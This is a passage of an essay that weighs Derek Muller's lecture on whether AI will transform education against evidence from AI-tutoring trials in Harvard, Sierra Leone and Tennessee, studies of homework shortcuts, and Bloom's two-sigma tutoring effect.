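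This is weaker support for Muller than it seems, because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of those with access ever did, and about 40 percent of these had a single session. If the whole drop of 0.29 came from that 15 percent, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations, which is hard to believe when many of them used the assistant only once. Bartanen therefore doubts that using it caused the drop. With only 30 instructors, differences in how they taught or graded could also have affected the result.

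The assistant also wasn't much of a tutor. By default it gave direct answers, and only two instructors ended the term using the setting that guided students toward an answer. Jing Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings concern the assistant as the university set it up. The trial is a good reason to test such tools before giving them to everyone, but it is weak evidence that students learned less because AI did their work.

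### Homework, exams and Muller's remedies

The last person to ask Muller a question graded papers for a quantum mechanics course. The students had done abysmally on the midterm, although nothing in their assignments had suggested trouble, and the grader suspected them of copying solutions from ChatGPT. The gap alone does not prove that they copied, because students have always had more time on homework and could consult books and friends. Muller recalled that his own students in Sydney, years before ChatGPT, had averaged 40 percent on midterms he considered fair.

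Larger datasets make the grader's suspicion more credible. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analyzed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve the word problems fell by 26.9 percent. The drop was 31.3 percent in high school and 9.0 percent in middle school, and fifth graders showed no detectable change. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto also found that students built less knowledge, which suggests that the drop in study time was not simply a gain in efficiency.

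Grades on unsupervised work have risen too, but only slightly. Hausman and colleagues used records of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university to estimate that AI raised average grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mainly on take-home work. They took this as a sign that AI was replacing students' effort. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) argues that researchers still need to check whether this explanation holds at other universities.

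Muller told the grader that students might have to do assignments under the same conditions as midterms, perhaps in an "AI isolation booth". This went further than the in-class writing and partly AI-free exams he had already suggested. He was more concerned with making sure students practice during the term than with catching cheats, since by the midterm it is too late to start practicing.

Some evidence suggests that tests taken without AI can distinguish between students whose assisted work looks the same. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site for competitive programmers that enforces no limit on AI. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI generally improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to teams for two major contests that prohibit AI. The study's explanation is that qualifying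 for these contests weeds out people who let AI replace their practice, but not those who use it alongside practice. The data are correlational, so talent or motivation could account for part of the difference.

The grader objected to moving everything into the exam room. Advanced physics problems can take an hour each, so a three-hour exam may contain only three of them. Muller agreed this was a good point and had no solution. He said courses need assessments at some point, and students who have not learned the material should not graduate. His argument justifies the exam, but it does not give students supervised practice on problems too long for a class.

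Tutorials may fill part of that gap. A student can spend days on a problem at home and then explain the solution to a tutor, who will soon notice if the student doesn't understand it. *What's Old Is New* (2026) compared small-group tutorials with ordinary homework in a probability course and found that students learned more with the tutorials. Tutorials take more staff time than collecting homework does, but Muller had already accepted that. When someone asked how to give a hundred students the personal attention that ten can get, he said schools need more teachers, just as a town with more leaking pipes needs more plumbers.

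## Whether AI can transform education, and how the talk was received

Muller predicted, based on the history of earlier technologies and his view of what teachers are for, that AI will not revolutionize education.

### A century of predicted revolutions

Muller started with Thomas Edison, who said in 1922 that film was "destined to revolutionize our educational system" and would largely replace textbooks within a few years. Edison also rated textbooks as 2 percent efficient and film as 98 percent, and Muller had no idea where the numbers came from. Similar promises followed:

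- In the 1930s, radio was going to bring an expert's voice into a thousand classrooms at once, leaving the adult in each room with little to do but keep order.
- In the 1950s it was television. Researchers gave a lecture in one room, showed it on closed-circuit television in the next, and found no significant difference in what the two audiences learned.
- In the 1980s, enthusiasts thought computers would supply the interactivity that had been missing. This was the hope behind teaching children to program a turtle.
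- In the 1990s it was video discs, which Muller remembered from his own high school.
- Around 2012 it was massive open online courses, or MOOCs. Muller showed headlines that first announced a revolution, then explained why it would not happen, and then wondered whether it might happen after all.

Elon Musk has said that AI will be like having Einstein as a teacher for every child. Muller compared this to the hope of radio's promoters, who also wanted to give many students the best teacher.

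Muller had made this argument before, in the 2014 Veritasium video *This Will Revolutionize Education*. His description of the video, reproduced by Films For Action, gives two reasons why internet video would not revolutionize education either. The first is that no medium is inherently better than another, so an animation doesn't necessarily teach more than a still diagram. The second is that learning is a social activity. He also wrote that he had discussed the subject with CGP Grey, another maker of educational videos, whose view differed significantly from his. Grey had predicted in 2012 that software would become a personal tutor for every student. Muller reached his conclusion years before chatbots could tutor anyone, and he extended it to AI in the lecture.

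The history of film, radio and television in education is a good reason to distrust new claims of a revolution, but it cannot show that an AI tutor will fail. Those media give every student the same lesson, whatever each one has misunderstood, while the tutor in Muller's opening clip told a boy that he had picked the wrong side of the triangle and explained how to find the right one.

Computers were interactive too, but programming a turtle is not much like having a tutor. A closer predecessor to AI tutors is mathematics software that adjusts the problems to the student and offers prewritten hints. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the usual gain from such software at 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. That is an improvement, though not a revolution, and the older software could not discuss with a student why an answer was wrong.

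Muller's list also leaves out the technologies that did change education. *Review of Brave New Words* counts writing, the printing press and public libraries among the earlier revolutions. Even the television experiment is less discouraging than he made it sound. If students in the next room learn just as much, one lecturer can teach twice as many people, even though each student learns no more than before.

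### Sal Khan's case for AI tutors

One of the books Muller held up as an example of the hype was Sal Khan's *Brave New Words: How AI Will Revolutionize Education* (2024). Khan founded Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, and his son was in the opening clip. Khan argues that a personal tutor is one of the best things a student can have, that few families can afford one, and that AI can make one available to everybody. Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, asks questions and gives hints instead of answers, which is meant to preserve the effort Muller worries about losing.

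In *What Khan Academy's Founder Thinks About AI in Education*, Khan wrote that he would always choose an amazing teacher with no technology over amazing technology with no teacher. According to ProMarket, he expects AI to do the work of three teaching assistants, helping to grade, plan lessons and keep track of students. Students would get much of their instruction at home and use class time for assignments and discussion. He and Muller agree that students need teachers, but disagree about how much more students would learn if each also had an AI tutor.

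Khan has since lowered his expectations. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said of Khanmigo in an interview published in 2026 (WSB-TV, *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*). He compared the chatbot to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom waiting for students to ask for help, which most never do. Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of education technology, complained in Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* that there had never been much reflection on the field's history of failure. Her complaint is close to Muller's point about Edison.

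Khan denies that AI tutoring has failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he says he was talking about the first version, and that the new one prompts students to explain their answers instead of waiting for them to ask. He also mentions a demonstration he filmed with his son in May 2024, in which the tutor could see and discuss what they drew. This appears to be the clip Muller showed. Khan writes that the abilities Khanmigo would need to do this outside a demonstration are only now starting to appear, so Muller's audience saw a better tutor than the one students had.

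### Teachers as personal trainers

Muller illustrated the problem of the tutor nobody approaches with his own analogy to exercise. The world is full of heavy objects, he said, yet most people are not muscular. Gyms have all the equipment anyone needs, but people lack a trainer who expects them to turn up and demands one more repetition, and perhaps a group going through the same thing. The heavy objects stand for information and the trainer for the teacher.

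The comparison separates two parts of a teacher's job, explaining the material and getting students to work on it. An AI tutor could explain very well and still give students no reason to use it. But a deadline, a parent or a compulsory study period can also make students practice, and teachers can't always get them to. When someone asked how to get people excited about not understanding something, Muller said there might be no way to interest a person who isn't interested. He thinks his own videos succeed because the internet lets him gather people from all over the world who are already interested.

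When asked about scale, Muller said that schools should have more teachers. The questioner objected that there can never be enough. Muller replied that in a way there already are, and that the goal should be to get more teachers and make them better. He suspected that education might be close to as good as it can get, and was more optimistic about disrupting American health care.

Hiring more teachers is a reasonable plan for a school system that can find and pay them. It helps less in rural Sierra Leone, where Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) notes that qualified teachers are scarce. Even in rich countries, human tutoring costs far more than AI tutoring. Oreopoulos and Low put intensive human tutoring at several thousand dollars per student per year, and Khan Academy with Khanmigo at about $15. At that price, an AI tutor could be worth having even if it were much worse than a human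 one, as long as the student would otherwise have no tutor.

### The two-sigma effect

Muller conceded that a convincingly human AI might be a very powerful teacher. He based this on the two-sigma effect, telling the audience that students with a one-on-one tutor perform two standard deviations better than everyone else. Khan relies on the same research in his book (eCampus News, 2024).

The number comes from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that tutored students scored about two standard deviations above students in ordinary classes. An improvement that large would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Bloom relied mainly on short experiments by two of his doctoral students. The tutored students also took extra tests and had to correct their mistakes before moving on, so having a tutor was not the only difference between the groups.

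Later estimates are much smaller. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the average effect of tutoring across randomized trials is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which would take the average student to about the 62nd percentile. This is still one of the largest effects of anything schools have tried. But it suggests that an AI indistinguishable from a good human tutor would bring a solid improvement, though a much smaller one than Muller or Khan had in mind when they cited Bloom's figure.

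### AI tutors with and without a teacher

Recent trials of AI tutors were not designed to test Muller's claims, but they differed widely in how much teachers had to do. In the trial most favorable to AI, published in 2025, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues studied 194 Harvard students in an introductory physics course. Students in the course normally solved problems together in class with help from instructors. For the trial, each student had one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, in random order. One lesson covered surface tension and the other covered fluid flow.

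Students who used the AI tutor had a median score of 4.5 on a test straight after the lesson, while those taught in class had a median of 3.5. The median before the lessons was 2.75, so the gain was 1.75 points with the tutor and 0.75 in class. Students also typically spent less time with the tutor, 49 minutes instead of an hour. Harvard University (2024) reported that Miller found the result "shocking" because the course was already very well taught.

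These students learned a great deal with no teacher present, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Muller's claim that learning depends on other people. But their instructors had written the lessons and given the tutor step-by-step solutions, and the students were taking a course with classmates, deadlines and grades. The study covered only two lessons, so it could not show whether they would have kept going by themselves for a whole term. Kestin and colleagues suggested using AI to introduce new material before class so that teachers could spend class time on advanced problems and group work, which is much like what Khan wants.

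Google and its partner Fab AI ran a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics classes. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Half the classes, chosen at random within each school and grade, were to use Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers ran every lesson, including those with Gemini, in which the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up.

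The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, though the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Students used the tutor much as its designers had hoped. Only 5 percent of their conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer, and 69 percent of the students completed the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. The benefit was larger for students who started ahead in mathematics, rising by 0.195 for each standard deviation. On that estimate, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for a student who started one below.

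Google said the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. This matches Muller's view, but the trial could not test it, because no group used Gemini without a teacher. The Gemini classes also got devices, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure, and some of the gain may have come from these changes.

In the Tennessee trial, an adult was in the room but the students decided whether to use the tutor. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools where students who were behind in mathematics already attended short daily sessions in small groups. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued with their usual extra help, which often included other practice software.

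Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year, and 0.08 in the second year, when they practiced more. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of a full second year in the program. Oreopoulos and Low calculated this by scaling up the second-year result to allow for students who had left the sessions, so it is too high if those students were still benefiting from earlier practice. All three figures measure the effect of the whole program. Per hour of practice, students learned about as much as students in other research who used Khan Academy without AI.

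Khanmigo could hardly have made much difference, because students rarely used it. Although 96 percent tried it at least once, the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17 percent of the exercises where they had made a mistake. When students did write, they mostly answered its questions in a word or two or clicked a suggested prompt. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In the middle of the second year, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this produced no detectable change. The larger redesign that Khan describes came after the trial.

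Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. This fits Muller's gym analogy well. Still, the adults in Tennessee got students to practice for about half an hour a week, far more than most people do when they use Khan Academy by choice, though not to talk to the tutor. In Sierra Leone, the lessons consisted of talking to the tutor. The two trials differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the results, but they suggest that what a teacher does with the tutor matters, and that having a teacher nearby may not be enough.

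Another trial came closer to testing the personal trainer idea. Researchers randomly assigned students to use an AI reading tutor alone or with a trained helper, who could motivate them and fix technical problems. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school students who read well in another, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Oreopoulos and Low, describing what appears to be the same trial, say that the helpers increased use of the tutor but did not raise achievement. Perhaps the extra use was too small to matter, but the finding does not fit Muller's claim that people see results when someone makes them do their repetitions.

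### How people received the talk

Teachers seem to have welcomed the lecture. Ashley McCarl Palmer, a teacher in residence at the Perimeter Institute, said that teachers in the audience and those watching elsewhere "felt heard, seen and empowered". She also spoke of "powerful waves" among teachers around the world. The Perimeter Institute published these remarks in its own account of an event it hosted, so they are better evidence of the mood in the theater than of any wider influence.

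Peco and Ruth Gaskovski give a more independent account in their essay for School of the Unconformed. They talked to several teachers who had heard for years that technology would make them obsolete and were relieved to hear Muller say otherwise. The Gaskovskis considered his answer about scale a highlight of the evening, though it had not satisfied the questioner. One reader, a librarian who teaches research methods, commented that she planned to ask for a classroom without computers and have students write their bibliographies by hand before typing them.

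In their essay, the Gaskovskis write that relationships "cannot be mechanized", a question Muller had left open in his lecture. They add arguments he did not make, about falling reading scores and the advantages of paper over screens. In a footnote, they repeat his mistaken claim about hard-to-read print.

Before Muller applied the idea to chatbots, Jesse Saffron recommended his earlier video in a short notice for National Review and suggested that the setting in which people learn may matter more than how information reaches them.

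People in the audience pressed Muller harder than these writers did. One agreed that "revolutionize" was the wrong word, but said that having so much material on the internet had completely changed their own education, and asked what word he would use instead. Muller chose "tool". He granted that the internet has been huge for independent learners, but he did not think it had changed classrooms much, at least compared with how much smartphones have changed the rest of life. His prediction is therefore narrower than it first sounded. AI could help millions of people who study on their own, including many who have no good teacher, without revolutionizing education by his standard.
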